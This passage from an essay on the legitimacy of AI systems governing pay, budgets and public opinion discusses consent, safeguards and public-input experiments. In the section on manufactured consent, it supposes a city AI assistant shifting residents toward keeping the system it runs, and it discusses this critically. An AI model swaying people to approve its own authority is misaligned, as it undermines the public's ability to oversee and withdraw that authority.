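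If a customer, a shareholder and Luis, the courier, had to choose a pay rule without knowing which of them they were, they might let pay vary with demand but set a minimum, because any of them might turn out to be Luis. This is a good way to find a fair rule, but it doesn't give the platform the right to impose one. Nobody has actually agreed to the rule, and Lazar thinks hypothetical consent is worth nothing.

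Later work puts more weight on real procedures. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that the principles for assistants should come from fair public deliberation and have people's active support. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling understand alignment as treating people's claims fairly, and they also look for principles that result from suitable processes.

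A procedure that uses only the principles everyone accepts isn't neutral. If some residents think hard-working people deserve more and others disagree, a budget that ignores who deserves more gives the second group what it wanted. A vote at least lets the first group try to win next time.

### Consent that the system produced

All these procedures rely on what people think, which an AI system can change. If the system persuades people to accept its authority, their acceptance can't show that it deserved that authority. This is the same circularity as with created wants, except that the system creates its own authorisation.

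Suppose 45% of residents want to keep the budget system. Before a referendum, many ask the city's own assistant about it, and support rises to 55%. The effect might fade within months, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, but that would be too late if the referendum bound the city for four years.

Companies already use their products to influence votes about their own powers. In 2020 California voted on Proposition 22, which let ride and delivery companies keep treating their drivers as independent contractors. The companies spent more than 200 million dollars on the campaign and sent messages to drivers and customers through their apps. Nearly 59% of voters approved the measure. Nobody knows whether the messages decided the result, but opponents had no comparable way to reach people as they used the apps.

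Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. Taken strictly, this rules out too much. Democracies teach children in state schools to value democracy, and we don't usually think this makes their later votes worthless. It seems to matter whether people could hear serious opposition and whether, as in Christman's test, they would still agree if they learned how someone had influenced them. Pupils at a decent school can read democracy's critics and grow up to vote against the government, but a resident whose only source of information is the city's AI assistant has no comparable way to hear opposing views and act on them.

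### Safeguards and what they miss

The simplest safeguard is the power to take a decision back from the AI. Priya can cancel her agent today, though this gets harder if only the agent has her passwords and travel history. The council can repeal its budget system in an evening, but if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to write a budget, it will probably have to keep the software. It could avoid this by having staff write part of the budget themselves each year, which would cost money but also give the council something to compare the system's work with. Luis can leave the platform, but that alone won't change its pay rule.

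People can also contest decisions. A European Union directive on platform work, adopted in 2024, gives workers a right to have a human explain and review important automated decisions. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. Such reviews needn't be expensive. If 1% of a platform's 40,000 couriers appealed each week and each appeal took half an hour, the platform would need five full-time reviewers. But an appeal usually checks only whether the system applied its rule correctly, so it is unlikely to help a courier when the rule itself is unfair.

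Independent information helps people notice unfair rules, and they may not need to understand the algorithm to do so. When the American delivery company Shipt changed its pay formula in 2020, workers sent screenshots of their pay to a text-message bot that a researcher at MIT had built with them. The pooled records showed that about 40% of those taking part were earning less. Danaher reasonably doubts that citizens can restore the balance by collecting their own data, because they still won't understand the algorithm, but the Shipt workers got evidence of the formula's effects without knowing the formula.

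The hardest safeguard to design is a limit on AI's influence over public opinion. A city could forbid its assistant to campaign for the budget system, and have an independent body send residents the arguments on both sides. It could also record what residents wanted before the system started. But an assistant can make the system look good just by answering ordinary questions about road repairs, and one that refused to discuss the subject would leave people less informed. Access to assistants from competing companies would help, unless those companies all hoped to sell the city the same kind of system.

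### Attempts at public control

Some researchers have tried letting people choose the rules that AI systems follow. In a 2022 study at DeepMind, Raphael Koster and colleagues had groups of four play an investment game for money. Players started with unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among them. After trying two rules, the players voted for the one they preferred.

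Suppose, to simplify, that one player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and another puts in both of his 2. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. If returns are proportional to the number of coins each put in, she gets 8 and he gets 3.2. An equal split gives each 5.6. If returns are instead proportional to the fraction of their own coins each put in, she gets about 3.7 and he gets about 7.5.

Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to find a rule that most people would vote for, using simulated players that had learned from real people's choices and votes. The resulting rule took account of how much each player started with, and gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of that. A majority of real players preferred it to each of the three simpler rules.

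This shows that an AI system can design a popular rule for a small game. It is weaker evidence about real budgets, where people disagree about much more than coins and live with the result for years. The players also chose only between rules that others offered them. Koster and colleagues warned that a majority could use such a method against a minority, and said they were not proposing government by AI.

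In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. About half the ideas in this public version overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The new model was about as capable as one trained on the company's version and showed less social bias on one test.

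The Collective Constitutional AI project showed that a company can turn public input into a working model. However, seeking broad agreement tended to remove divisive statements, and questions about who should get what are often divisive. Anthropic also decided how to run the process and what to do with the result. It later added a disability rights principle from the project to Claude 3's constitution, but it did not have to adopt anything.

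OpenAI ran a similar consultation in 2025. More than 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to contested questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the document, and where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some of the changes they suggested and rejected others. This may well have improved the document, but the participants only gave advice, and OpenAI made the decisions. Lazar's lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that cost-benefit analysis can't justify governing power, and that the right to govern has to come from the community's democratic authorisation.

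In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) argues that people, especially those whom AI systems affect in important ways, should decide together what the systems pursue. He reasons that AI systems maximise some measurable objective, that almost any objective creates winners and losers, and that companies will mostly choose objectives that raise profits. He thinks people also need control over data and computing, which he calls the "means of prediction", because a vote on objectives has little effect if someone else owns everything needed to carry them out.

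His approach also lets people see whom a system favours by calculating the welfare weights implied by its decisions, as Berry and colleagues did for radio stations. If spending a million dollars would bring benefits worth $3 million in the city's south or $2 million in its north, and the system spends it in the north, it is giving each dollar of benefit there at least one and a half times the weight of a dollar of benefit in the south. Residents could debate that ratio without understanding the software.

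Kasy looks to unions, journalists, courts and regulators to pressure companies into giving up control, because he doesn't expect their engineers' good intentions to make them do it. Strikes will lose force, however, if employers stop needing workers. Kasy also doesn't think giving people property rights over their own data is enough. Luis, for example, could sell his delivery records and still have no influence on the pay rule that the platform builds from everyone's records.

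Democratic control is difficult too, because the outcome depends on who votes. If everyone the delivery platform affects gets one vote, customers will vastly outnumber couriers and may vote for cheap deliveries and low pay. If only couriers vote, they may raise their pay at the expense of restaurants and of people who can't cook for themselves. Giving more votes to those with more at stake seems fairer, but someone has to decide how much each group has at stake, and the platform's system will probably hold the best data on that.
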